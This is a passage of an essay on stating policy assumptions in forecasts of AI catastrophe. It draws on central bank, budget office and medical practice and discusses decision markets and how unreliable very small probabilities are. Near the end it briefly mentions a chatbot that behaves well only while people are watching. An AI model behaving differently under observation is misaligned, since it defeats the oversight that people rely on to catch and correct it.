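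Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much mitigation it would take to make the risk very small. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the US would probably be enough. Lifland thinks it would take many years, which would probably require an agreement with China because the US lead is much shorter than that. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible. If both forecast a very small risk on the condition that people do enough, they would be assuming very different policies.

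### No estimate for a cut

None of these studies estimates what the risk would be if governments or developers withdrew the measures they already have. The Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities under business as usual already includes whatever protection developers and governments were providing in late 2025, so it is not an estimate of the risk without safety work.

It is tempting to work out the missing number from the other two, but the answer depends entirely on what one assumes about the existing measures:

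- If they do nothing, the risk after a cut stays at 21.5%.
- If removing them adds as many points as the pragmatic efforts would take away, it rises to 31%.
- If removing them multiplies the risk by as much as the pragmatic efforts would divide it, it rises to about 38.5%.

The risk without mitigation could be higher still, because people often adopt the cheapest and most effective precautions first. If they have done so here, existing measures reduce the risk more than any that governments might add.

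The epidemic study comes closer because it names the safeguards, but its experts estimated the effect of the full package when some protection already existed. Active Site removed biosecurity safeguards from the models it used in 2025, so developers must have built them in. An expert who assumed developers would keep those safeguards would have included their effect in both the 1.25% and the 0.4%, and would need to give a third estimate for the risk if developers removed them.

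Anthropic's delay is the only measure here that is already in force. The AI Futures Project compared the world with the delay to the world without it, so its estimate also implies that cancelling the delay at the start would have brought dangerous capabilities forward by the same 2 to 3 days. But the delay is a small, temporary measure at a single company, so the estimate doesn't indicate what would happen if a government closed its AI safety institute or a developer dissolved its alignment team.

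An estimate for a cut of that size would also have to account for how others react. Other funders might step in, which would make the cut less harmful. Saeri and colleagues worry about the opposite. Their experts thought developers and governments bore the most responsibility for reducing AI risk, but competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage and tempts companies to lobby for weaker rules. Safety efforts by developers and governments could therefore weaken together, and an estimate that changed only one of them would then be too low.

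## How forecasters can state their policy assumptions

A forecaster who expects governments to keep paying for AI safety work can say so next to the forecast. Central banks, budget offices and medical statisticians already do something similar, because their forecasts also depend on later decisions, often made by people who read the forecasts.

### Interest rates at the Bank of England

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to keep inflation at 2%. It needs an inflation forecast to choose a rate, but inflation depends partly on the rates it will choose. The Bank therefore assumes a path for interest rates. For its main forecast, it has traditionally used the path implied by financial market prices, and for a second version it assumes that rates stay where they are.

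In his independent review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024), a former head of the US Federal Reserve, stresses that the Bank's main forecast isn't necessarily what its Monetary Policy Committee expects to happen. The forecast takes the government's announced tax and spending plans as given and bases energy prices on futures markets. These conventions spare the committee from publicly predicting its own decisions or the government's.

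A central bank's rate-setting committee can also send a signal by publishing a forecast that assumes the interest rates markets expect. If the forecast shows inflation still above 2% in two or three years, traders can infer that the committee thinks rates should be higher than that. A government agency could likewise publish a forecast of AI risk under present policies to show that those policies are too weak.

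The convention works badly when hardly anyone believes the assumption. Bernanke gives three examples:

- In February 2021 the Bank projected high unemployment because it assumed that the government would stop paying the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic. Most people expected the payments to continue, but the government hadn't yet announced it.
- In August 2022 it projected high inflation and a long recession, on the assumption that the government would do nothing to help households with energy bills.
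- In November 2022 it projected a long recession, largely because markets implied higher interest rates than the committee probably expected.

Bernanke called the Bank "assiduous" about stating its assumptions, but he worried that people who missed them would lose confidence in the Bank or become too gloomy about the economy. He recommended that the committee regularly compare the likely effects of different policies, publish the most useful comparisons, and give less prominence to the main forecast. He wanted warnings strong enough "to penetrate media coverage" whenever the committee disagreed with an assumption behind a forecast.

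Bernanke was much less keen on letting the committee offset an assumption it disagrees with by adjusting another part of the forecast so that the total looks right. He objected that this would mislead markets about which interest rates the committee thinks are needed. An AI forecaster who finds "business as usual" unrealistic may be tempted to quietly adjust the forecast too, but should publish a second figure instead.

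*Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Bank's main forecast now has to be one that most of the committee considers a reasonable baseline, with alternative scenarios alongside it where appropriate. Each member can also explain their own view in the published minutes. In April 2026, with energy prices very uncertain because of war in the Middle East, the Bank published three scenarios and no main forecast. By November it had gone back to a main forecast, with two scenarios beside it. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) describes one scenario with another sharp rise in energy prices and one with weaker demand, and illustrates how interest rates might need to respond in each.

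In *Central reservations*, a speech by a member of the committee, Taylor (2026) points out that the April scenarios varied the size of the energy shock together with how strongly wages and other prices responded to it. A reader who compared the mildest scenario with the worst couldn't tell how much of the difference came from each. Taylor showed all nine combinations instead, which separates the two effects but makes a crowded chart. The same problem can arise when an AI forecaster compares keeping a safety programme with cutting it. If the forecast for cutting it also assumes faster AI progress for unrelated reasons, the difference between the two forecasts isn't the effect of the cut alone.

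Taylor also wants the Bank to reconsider its use of the market path, which has predicted interest rates poorly for at least 20 years. The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand publish their own forecasts of the rates they will set and base their economic forecasts on them. Staff there told Bernanke that markets treat these as forecasts rather than promises. More central banks are now publishing such projections, according to *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) from the BIS, an international institution that serves central banks.

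### Budgets under current law

The US Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the federal budget for Congress, makes the simpler assumption in its main ten-year projections that tax and spending laws will generally stay as they are. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) gives the cut-off dates for its latest set. The economic forecast reflects trade policy as of 20 November 2025 and laws as of 3 December, and the budget projections also include laws in place by 14 January 2026.

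The office can then measure a proposal against this baseline. In its analysis of the president's budget, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) found that the proposals would raise defence spending by $2.4 trillion over ten years and lower other discretionary spending (the part that Congress sets each year) by $2.6 trillion. It first updated the baseline for laws passed since February, so that it wouldn't attribute their effects to the president's plan.

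The Congressional Budget Office covers policy changes and economic surprises in separate documents. *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* describes four scenarios in which the economy differs from the forecast. They add between $166 billion and $379 billion to a projected ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion. Readers can therefore see the effect of each kind of change on its own.

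A current-law projection can be a poor prediction. If a tax cut is due to expire in 2028, the projection will include the extra revenue even if everybody expects Congress to extend the cut. But the office doesn't have to guess what Congress will do, and members of Congress can see what an extension would cost.

For AI, "current law" would be too narrow, because much of the mitigation is voluntary. No law required Anthropic to delay its training run, for example. A forecaster could instead assume current practice, giving a cut-off date and listing the measures included. The date determines whether the forecast includes a testing rule that a government has announced but not yet adopted.

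### Patients with and without treatment

Doctors often use a patient's predicted risk to decide on treatment. But the records used to make the prediction usually include patients who received that treatment, as with the asthmatic patients in the pneumonia project. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) show in *Prediction meets causal inference* that "the risk" can then mean several different things.

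They illustrate this with 2,045 Dutch patients who started dialysis between 1997 and 2007, of whom 749 later received a kidney transplant. These are the results over ten years for a patient aged 50 who starts on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood:

| Question | Answer | What it assumes about transplants |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is death if nobody gets a transplant? | 59–62% | there are none |
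| How likely is death under usual care? | about 43% | availability and allocation stay as they were |
| How likely is death before a transplant? | about 34% | availability and allocation stay as they were |
| How likely is the patient to be alive without having had a transplant? | 5% | availability and allocation stay as they were |

A patient who wants to know what will probably happen needs the 43%. It is like an unconditional forecast of AI catastrophe because it includes the treatment doctors are expected to give. Someone deciding whether transplants are worthwhile also needs the 59–62%. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that the other three figures can't guide a decision about whether to start treatment, because they stop being accurate if doctors change how they treat patients.

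Calculators like QRISK3 are widely used to estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. QRISK3's developers used records of people who weren't taking statins at the start, but some of those people began taking them later. This lowered the estimates, so a doctor who reads the result as the risk without statins will underestimate that risk and may decide not to prescribe statins.

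Researchers can estimate the usual-care risk fairly easily if they keep following patients after treatment. To estimate the untreated risk, they also need repeated measurements of whatever led doctors to treat some patients and not others, such as blood results. They can then give extra weight to the untreated patients who resemble treated ones. For example, if three out of four similar patients have had transplants, the fourth counts as four people.

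Even then, the estimate depends on three assumptions:

- The records include everything that affected both the decision to treat and the patient's chances. Statisticians call this exchangeability.
- An untreated patient's risk would be the same in a world where the treatment didn't exist. This is consistency, and it fails if people take better care of themselves because they know that no treatment is available.
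- Some patients of every type went untreated for the whole period. This is positivity. If doctors treat every patient of some type within a year, the data can't show what happens to such patients without treatment after that.

An AI forecaster can't meet these conditions, because there is only one world to observe, it has always had some safety work, and it hasn't had a catastrophe. Consistency is doubtful too, because developers might become more careful, or less, if they knew a government had stopped testing their models. So an estimate of the risk after a cut to safety work has to come from judgement, and the forecaster should say so.

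Van Geloven (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, argues that developers must make clear which treatment conditions a prediction assumes, and that they should give the risk under each option if the prediction is meant to guide treatment. Medical researchers often fail to do this. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death among dialysis patients. For five of the models, the researchers didn't report how they had dealt with transplants, so nobody can interpret those models' figures.

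### A template for AI forecasts

Using these conventions, a forecaster could publish seven things along with an estimate of AI risk:

1. The outcome, and the date by which it would happen.
2. The measures that count as mitigation, as they stood on a stated day.
3. The risk if people strengthen, hold or cut those measures.
4. The chance of each of those paths.
5. Whether the figures describe a correlation or the effect of the policy.
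6. A date for reviewing the forecast.
7. One sentence fit for quotation, with the condition in it.

On the fifth item, suppose governments would cut safety work mainly if AI turned out not to be very dangerous. The risk in futures where they make a cut might then be only 2%, even if a cut made tomorrow would raise it to 6%. The 2% reflects the correlation between cuts and less dangerous AI, and forecasters should use it when averaging over possible policy paths to get an unconditional forecast. The 6% reflects the effect of a cut, so an official deciding whether to make one needs that figure. A forecaster can estimate it by imagining that a government cuts safety work for a reason unrelated to AI, such as a banking crisis. If the two figures differ, the forecaster should publish both.

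The table applies the template to the invented 1.5% forecast, in which the risk is 1% if governments maintain current safety effort and 6% if they cut it. The other details are also invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and date | an AI catastrophe | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 |
| Mitigation | not stated | public funding for AI safety research and government testing of new models, as of 1 December 2026 |
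| Risk if strengthened | not stated | not estimated |
| Risk if held | not stated | 1% |
| Risk if cut | not stated | 6% if governments end both measures by 2028 |
| Chance of each path | not stated | held 90%, cut 10%, strengthened close to zero |
| Unconditional forecast | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Correlation or effect | not stated | both, because the forecaster expects any cut to come from budget pressure unrelated to AI; the figures are judgements and allow for developers' likely reactions |
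| Review | none | 1 December 2027, or when a government announces a cut |
| Sentence for quotation | "The chance of an AI catastrophe is 1.5%." | "If governments keep up their AI safety work, the chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 is about 1%; if they end it, about 6%." |

The forecaster's unconditional forecast is still 1.5%, but an official who wants to close the programme can now see that the forecaster expects closing it to add 5 percentage points to the risk.

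The table also lacks an estimate of the risk if governments strengthen their safety work, an outcome the forecaster gave almost no chance. This omission barely affects the unconditional forecast. If the forecaster moved 10 percentage points of probability from "held" to "strengthened" and put the risk in that case at 0.5%, the total would fall only from 1.5% to 1.45%. But a government considering whether to expand the programme would need an estimate of the risk if it did.

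The sentence for quotation leaves out the 1.5% because that figure is the easiest to misuse, and readers who want it can find it in the table. The condition comes before the number, so a journalist who stops quoting at the semicolon still includes "if governments keep up their AI safety work". If the sentence began "The chance is about 1%", a journalist shortening it would cut the condition first.

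A government's own forecasters may be unable to publish the chance of each path. Bernanke found that the Bank avoids including government policies that ministers haven't announced, even likely ones, because doing so could seem to pre-empt the government's decisions. A public AI safety institute would face a similar problem if it announced a 10% chance that ministers would close it. It could still publish the 1% and the 6%, and leave outsiders to estimate how likely closure is.

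### What to do at the review

When a forecast changes, a written policy assumption lets readers check whether the forecaster was wrong. Taylor describes how Bank staff studied their largest recent error, for inflation in late 2022. They reran the models they had used in August 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine, replacing their assumptions about energy prices and other factors with what actually happened. Energy prices and other global factors, rather than misjudgments about how the British economy works, explained much of the error.

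An AI forecaster can't measure an error in a forecast for 2100, but can explain a revision in the same way. Suppose that at the review in 2027 the 1.5% has become 3%. The chance of a cut has risen from 10% to 30%, and the forecaster has also become more worried about the technology, so that the risk is now 1.5% if safety work continues and 6.5% if governments cut it:

Old risks, new politics: 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%

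New risks, new politics: 0.7 × 1.5% + 0.3 × 6.5% = 3%

Politics accounts for 1 point of the increase and the technology for half a point. Without the table, a reader who saw the forecast double might conclude that AI had become twice as dangerous.

A forecaster can name events that would change the forecast and promise to review it when one happens, because a fixed review date isn't always enough. For example, the biosecurity experts' 0.3% estimate was out of date as soon as AI passed the biology test that they thought would raise the risk to 1.5%.

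### Whether conditions survive quotation

No experiment appears to have measured how often readers or journalists keep a policy condition when they repeat a forecast. Even a forecaster's own publicity can easily leave the condition out of a headline. One chart in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026 Press Conference* (2026) is headed "Inflation is projected to return to the 2% target this year". The condition, that interest rates follow the market path, appears only in the smaller line below.

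People sometimes keep a forecast's stated assumption when they repeat the forecast. Metals Mine's *UK Monetary Policy Report* (2025) reproduces a one-line social media post from a financial news service, which gave the Bank of England's inflation forecast as 2.5% in a year "based on market interest rates". The post was for traders, who care a lot about that assumption, but newspaper readers may not. Two examples also don't show how often such assumptions are kept or dropped.

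The experiments closest to this topic test whether people can handle uncertainty in a forecast. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) first compared several ways of showing uncertainty to experts and the general public, including ranges, dot plots and speedometer-style dials. Fan charts, which show a widening band of possible outcomes around the central forecast, were best at conveying both the forecast and the uncertainty.

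McMahon and colleagues then gave 1,600 people in the UK a series of inflation forecasts and showed them the errors. At first, a single number kept people's expectations slightly closer to the forecast than a fan chart did. Expectations drifted after the forecasts had missed, especially when inflation moved away from the target. They found that fan charts considerably reduced this drift, which is evidence against Bernanke's recommendation to scrap the charts. He had heard from journalists and people in financial markets that the public took little notice of the charts. The Bank has kept them for now.

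An earlier laboratory experiment is less encouraging. Rholes and Petersen (2020) asked participants to predict inflation one and two periods ahead in a simulated economy that responded to their combined predictions. A single-number projection from the central bank reduced disagreement and made predictions more rational. When the central bank also showed the range of uncertainty, much of the benefit disappeared. Participants made larger errors and found the central bank less credible.

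In both experiments, a single number had an advantage at the start. The results differ mainly on whether showing the uncertainty is worth it, and the later experiment suggests that it is once some forecasts have gone wrong. But a range around one number doesn't show how the risk depends on a decision, as two separate numbers would. Someone could understand a fan chart and still forget that a 1% risk assumes continued safety work.

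Explaining the reason for the condition may help. In preliminary results from *Teach, don't give?* (McMahon, Rholes and Rickards, 2026), people taught how parts of the economy work made predictions more like those of experts, even months later. A reader who learns that the risk is low *because* people are testing and correcting AI systems might remember this better than a bare "if". This is a guess, but it would be inexpensive to test.

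### Objections

If a forecaster publishes several numbers, each side can pick the one it likes. An opponent of safety spending could accurately quote the 1%, and a campaigner the 6%. Bernanke had a similar worry, and advised the Bank not to publish every scenario in case it confused the public. Taylor adds that people tend to assume the middle of three scenarios is the most likely. In the template, safety work continues unchanged on the middle path, so a forecaster who thinks another path is more likely should say so prominently.

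A single number can also be used selectively, since an official can already quote the 1.5% in favour of a cut. An official who quotes the 1% with its condition gives a reason to keep the programme, and if the official drops the condition, anyone can check the published sentence and point this out. Two numbers are probably enough for most purposes. Nine, as in Taylor's chart, would be too many for non-specialists.

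A more serious objection is that few people read the conditions attached to a forecast. The Bank's experience in 2021 and 2022 supports this, even though the Bank has far more practice at explaining itself than any AI forecaster. Forecasters would be unwise to rely on a footnote, or on the table itself, to reach the public.

A forecaster can limit the damage by considering how misleading each figure would be if it were quoted without its condition. The 1% would understate the forecaster's overall expectation of 1.5% by half a percentage point, while the 6% would overstate it by 4.5 points. So if the forecaster has room for only one number, the figure for the likelier path is less misleading as a prediction. It still doesn't help anyone decide whether to cut safety work, but the few people who make that decision have staff who can read a ten-row table.

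In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that preventing misuse of forecasts is the policymaker's job, and they don't want forecasters to stop publishing in order to protect policymakers from being misled. That seems right, since an official who cites a forecast should find out what it means, but the official can't find out what a forecaster assumed if the forecaster never wrote it down.

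Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain clearly the process and evidence behind every forecast. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only ask researchers for numbers and publish the aggregate results. The explanation should include the policies the forecaster expects, because these can change the forecast severalfold. Once the forecaster has stated them, officials have no excuse for citing the 1.5% as proof that safety work can safely be cut.

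## Where conditional forecasts mislead

One forecaster put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if governments keep up AI safety work and 6% if they end it, on the convenient assumption that any cut would come from budget pressure unrelated to AI. Governments seem more likely to cut safety work when AI looks harmless. Catastrophe may then be rare in the futures where they cut it, and an official who reads an accurate forecast for those futures could conclude that cutting is safe.

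### A cut that looks safer than it is

Suppose nobody yet knows whether the hazard from AI is high or low, but governments will learn more before they set the safety budget. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | High hazard | Low hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Risk of catastrophe if effort is held | 4% | 0.1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if effort is cut | 20% | 0.5% |
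| Chance that governments cut | 5% | 50% |

A cut makes catastrophe five times as likely whether the hazard is high or low. Governments make one in 41% of all futures, which consist of 1% where the hazard is high (20% × 5%) and 40% where it is low (80% × 50%). The conditional forecasts are therefore

P(catastrophe | cut) = (1% × 20% + 40% × 0.5%) ÷ 41% ≈ 0.98%

P(catastrophe | held) = (19% × 4% + 40% × 0.1%) ÷ 59% ≈ 1.36%

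To find out what a cut would do, the forecaster has to keep the chance of a high hazard at 20% on both paths:

Risk if a government imposes a cut = 20% × 20% + 80% × 0.5% = 4.4%

Risk if a government holds effort = 20% × 4% + 80% × 0.1% = 0.88%

| | Effort held | Effort cut |
|---|---|---|
| Share of these futures with a high hazard | 32% | 2% |
| Conditional forecast | 1.36% | 0.98% |
| Risk if a government imposes the policy without knowing the hazard | 0.88% | 4.4% |

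The conditional forecasts differ from the last row because news of a cut is evidence that the hazard is low. But cutting the budget doesn't reduce that hazard, so a government that knows no more than the forecaster would raise the risk by about 3.5 percentage points by cutting, even though the conditional forecasts show a slightly lower risk with a cut.

Some existing conditional forecasts about AI may have this problem. In the 2023 study of sceptical and worried forecasters, five of the eleven sceptics would have left their estimates unchanged if certain regulation arrived. They may have thought the regulation useless, or they may have expected governments to regulate only after something alarming happened, so that the protection from the regulation was offset by the danger that prompted it.

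Forecasters can avoid the mistake by imagining a cut forced by a banking crisis, but governments rarely make such cuts, so the resulting forecast is hard to check.

### Scoring the path nobody takes

A government either keeps its safety programme or closes it, so forecasters never find out how accurate their forecast for the other choice was. Some forecasters can profit from this, as with the false traffic jam on Route A.

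The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999. People bet on what would happen under each option, the decision-maker compares the prices and picks an option, and the market refunds all bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can reward a lie. A company is choosing between solar and wind power, and the market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert to bet agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. The market pays experts for improving its forecast for the chosen option. If the expert lowers solar to one-third, the company picks wind and the expert earns nothing, having left the wind forecast unchanged. If the expert lowers solar only to just above two-fifths, the company picks solar and the expert can expect to be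 paid for improving that forecast.

If the expert is honest, the company picks wind and the market voids the solar forecast. The expert then earns nothing, because the solar forecast was the only one they improved. But if the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

In a market on AI safety budgets, an expert who discovered that closing a programme would be disastrous could profit from the discovery only if the government closed the programme.

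In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule can make honesty every expert's best strategy in such a market. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, showing that strict incentives for honesty are possible only if every option has some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks.

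Their simplest solution divides the expert's score by the probability of the option that the decision-maker chooses. If the government has a 1% chance of closing the programme, the market multiplies scores for forecasts about closure by 100. The expert's expected score for each forecast is then the same as if someone were certain to check it. But the decision-maker's possible loss grows without limit as the chance of an option approaches zero.

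Using the lottery to get honest forecasts would be expensive for AI safety. In the invented example, a 1% chance of a random cut adds 1% × (4.4% − 0.88%), or about 0.035 percentage points, to the risk. At the values Charles Jones uses, this added risk costs about $3,500 per person, assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone.

Chen and colleagues also show that a decision-maker can avoid the lottery by asking a single expert only to recommend an option, and paying the expert in a way that makes them want the same result as the decision-maker. But the decision-maker then doesn't learn how large the risk is under each option, and if the payment depends on whether a catastrophe happens by 2100, it comes too late to motivate anyone.

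*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, as the 2022 tournament on existential risks did. This doesn't require waiting for an outcome, so it works both for forecasts that assume safety work continues and for forecasts that assume it is cut. In one of the paper's studies, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as forecasters scored on real events.

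Narayanan and Kapoor accept that result but doubt that it carries over to AI extinction. The method assumes that forecasters get closer to the truth by working harder and have no easier way to guess what the others will say. But there is little evidence about AI extinction to find, however hard forecasters work, and they can now use the 2022 medians to guess each other's answers. A first survey on the effects of cutting safety work would at least avoid the second problem, because there would be no earlier median to copy.

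Researchers can also test forecasters in simulated worlds. Nobody can rerun history to check a counterfactual forecast, so IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations in its FOCUS programme on counterfactual forecasting. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. The forecaster gets a report on the state of the game and answers questions about its future, and then the game continues.

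A researcher can rerun a simulation with a different policy and score a person's forecasts for both versions. A good record in simulations would show that a forecaster can reason about policies that weren't adopted, but it would be weak evidence that they know what happens when a real government stops testing AI models.

### The 2025 argument about decision markets

In 2025 Hanson and the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued about whether decision markets suffer from the same confusion as the 0.98% forecast. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argued against "futarchy", Hanson's name for government by decision markets, on the grounds that prices in these markets mix what a decision would cause with what it would reveal. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made the same argument in 2015.

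Dynomight's best example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips the one with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for B. The trader wins if B is the heads coin. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

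Someone then ran this as a real market. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, quoting Dynomight's account, reports that traders bid B far above A while B's nature was secret. The prices became sensible once the organiser revealed it, 24 hours before the market closed.

Hanson agrees that the early prices were badly biased, but replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set prices and before someone decides. The market's organisers can avoid this by measuring prices just before the decision and letting people with inside information trade. If the date of the decision is uncertain, they can hold a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.

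This answer seems good for a market that closes minutes before a vote, but it helps little with published forecasts of AI catastrophe. A forecast made today of what will happen by 2100 if governments cut safety work by 2028 follows the sequence Hanson warns against, because governments will have two years to learn about AI before they decide.

The bias may be worst for options that look unlikely. A commenter under Dynomight's essay imagines a market on cancer treatments, including cutting off the patient's left leg. This is usually a terrible idea, but tests have a 1% chance of showing that it's the best treatment. Traders can bid up its price with little risk, because it will happen only if the tests favour it, and otherwise they'll get their money back. Someone forecasting the result of a deep and unlikely cut to AI safety may similarly imagine a world in which the cut turned out to make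 sense.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the problem remains even when the market makes the decision. One of its examples is a government bailout that would help the economy. Governments usually adopt bailouts when times are bad, so traders take approval as a sign of bad times and bet on a worse economy if the bailout is approved. The market can then reject it even though it would help. An AI safety programme that governments expand only when they're frightened could look harmful for the same reason.

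The essay's evidence from real markets is more limited. Ford once ran internal markets on whether customers would like possible car features, provided the company tested them. Features with low prices did even worse than the prices implied. The essay suggests that traders were thinking, "if management bothers to test it, it can't be that bad". But Ford may have cancelled bets on features it never showed to customers, which would make the results harder to interpret.

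Random decisions can separate cause from coincidence, and they don't have to be random cuts. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a decision market would otherwise approve. A reader of that piece asked whether the forecast would have to be specifically about the randomly rejected changes, and the invented example shows why it would.

Governments want to cut safety effort in 41% of futures, and a lottery now blocks one in twenty of those cuts. If the forecaster groups the blocked cuts with every other future in which effort continues, the "held" forecast falls only from 1.36% to 1.32%, so cutting still looks safer. If the forecaster reports the blocked cuts separately, their risk is 0.20%, compared with 0.98% for the cuts that go ahead. The lottery alone decides which cuts are blocked, so this comparison correctly shows that a cut multiplies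 the risk by about five.

A survey could use this idea without anyone holding a lottery. It could ask forecasters to suppose that a government has voted to close its safety programme, and then to estimate the risk of catastrophe in two cases, one where the closure goes ahead and one where a court blocks it on a technicality. Both estimates would account equally for whatever persuaded the government to vote for closure.

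### AI without mitigation

The commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* who compared AI risk to an asteroid would probably say that even this question has no good answer. Developers make their AI controllable to sell it, so on this view there is no world without mitigation to compare with.

This objection also applies to much smaller comparisons than "all mitigation or none". Training models on people's ratings of their answers grew partly out of safety research, and it became a standard way to make chatbots useful. A forecaster who tries to remove the safety work while holding capabilities fixed is therefore imagining a company that couldn't exist. If a developer closes its safety team and moves the staff to product reliability, it may be hard to tell whether the developer has cut mitigation at all. Some safety work could even increase the danger,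 by making AI dependable enough for people to put it in charge of power stations or weapons.

A government deciding on a budget needs to know what would happen if it withdrew particular measures while ordinary product work continued. For example, it might close its testing programme next January and repeal the law that gives the programme early access to new models.

What developers call their work also matters little. Suppose closing the programme would raise the risk from 1% to 6% if developers did nothing in response. If they took over enough of the testing to prevent two fifths of that increase, the risk would rise only to 4%. The forecaster should include their response because it is one of the effects of closing the programme. Including it makes the estimate harder, but the question is still clear.

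Product development also gives companies little reason to address some dangers. Customers who would soon notice a chatbot ignoring their instructions may not notice one that behaves well only while people are watching, and they have little reason to pay extra for safeguards that stop another customer from starting an epidemic.

The objection holds against a figure for risk with no mitigation at all, and against some of the reasons for low forecasts. Yann LeCun, for example, is confident that people won't build unsafe machines, but a legislature can't repeal that kind of vigilance, and a 50% cut in it would be hard to define. Even for climate change, where the commenter saw a clear baseline, researchers still argue about whether RCP8.5 ever described business as usual.

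### Probabilities near zero

Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust the 1% and the 6% as much as any single number. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and that none of these works for AI extinction.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among a reference class of similar drivers, and the estimate may vary by perhaps 20% depending on which drivers they choose. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

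Their example of a forecast based on theory comes from Sherlock Holmes, who can put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel. Nobody understands AI development that well. Some researchers use guesses about the human brain to estimate the computing power that AGI would need, but these estimates don't address loss of control.

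Forecasters are left with judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at no more than a hundredth of that.

A good track record can't settle who is right. Ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters for overestimating the probability of rare events, but penalizes them much more for underestimating it. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster whose estimates span a wide range has a reason to report one near the top.

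They explain in a footnote that a forecaster has a reason to report the average of the possible risks, even though the middle value might better express what the forecaster believes. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The middle value is 0.01%, but the average is 0.34%, almost all of it from the 1-in-100 possibility. A forecast close to the superforecasters' 0.38% can therefore come from someone who thinks the risk is probably no more than 1 in 10,000. Reporting the average still doesn't seem to be a bias, since anyone weighing costs against benefits should use it.

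Tetlock, who helped run the tournament, wrote with Karger and Atanasov in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing existential risk forecasts that people can act on, because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### Are differences any more reliable?

A budget decision depends on the difference between two risks. A forecaster could be badly wrong about both risks and still be right about the difference, if the two estimates share the same errors. The table uses estimates of 1% if safety work continues and 6% if governments cut it, on the assumption that each could be up to three times too high or too low.

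| Errors in the two estimates | Smallest possible effect of a cut | Largest possible effect of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| shared | 1.7 points higher (0.33% to 2%) | 15 points higher (3% to 18%) |
| separate | 1 point lower (3% to 2%) | 17.7 points higher (0.33% to 18%) |

If the errors are shared, the forecaster at least knows that a cut multiplies the risk by six, but if they're separate, the forecaster can't be sure that a cut raises the risk at all.

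Many of the big uncertainties about AI probably affect the risk with or without a safety programme. They include whether AI gets far beyond human abilities this century and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Developers can also test some measures directly, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did with deliberative alignment. So the proportion by which a measure reduces the risk may be easier to estimate than the risk itself.

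Forecasters can badly misjudge the difference between two conditions, though. In the laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology, the median forecast for success without AI was about double the actual rate, but the predicted 15-point benefit from AI didn't appear at all.

Nobody can run a controlled trial on catastrophes. By the usual statistical standards for medical trials, telling a 1% risk from a 6% risk would take about 200 Earths in each group.

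An official may not need to know the risk precisely, though. Suppose a programme costs $5 per person, or about $1.7 billion for the US, and would remove a tenth of the risk that everyone dies. If a life is worth $10 million, the programme is worth its cost when the risk without it is above 1 in 200,000. It would still be worth its cost if the superforecasters' 0.38% were several hundred times too high.

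Narayanan and Kapoor warn about this kind of arithmetic and compare some of it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They say that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would justify drastic steps such as stopping AI development, but that taking such steps on so little evidence would be very unwise.

The warning is weaker against a $5 programme, which restricts nobody, than against a ban. But the calculation would also justify a $5 defence against alien invasion if someone assumed that the risk was 1 in 200,000 and that the defence would cut it by a tenth. Supporters of an AI programme therefore need evidence that it would cut the risk by a tenth, which they're more likely to find than evidence for the exact chance of extinction.

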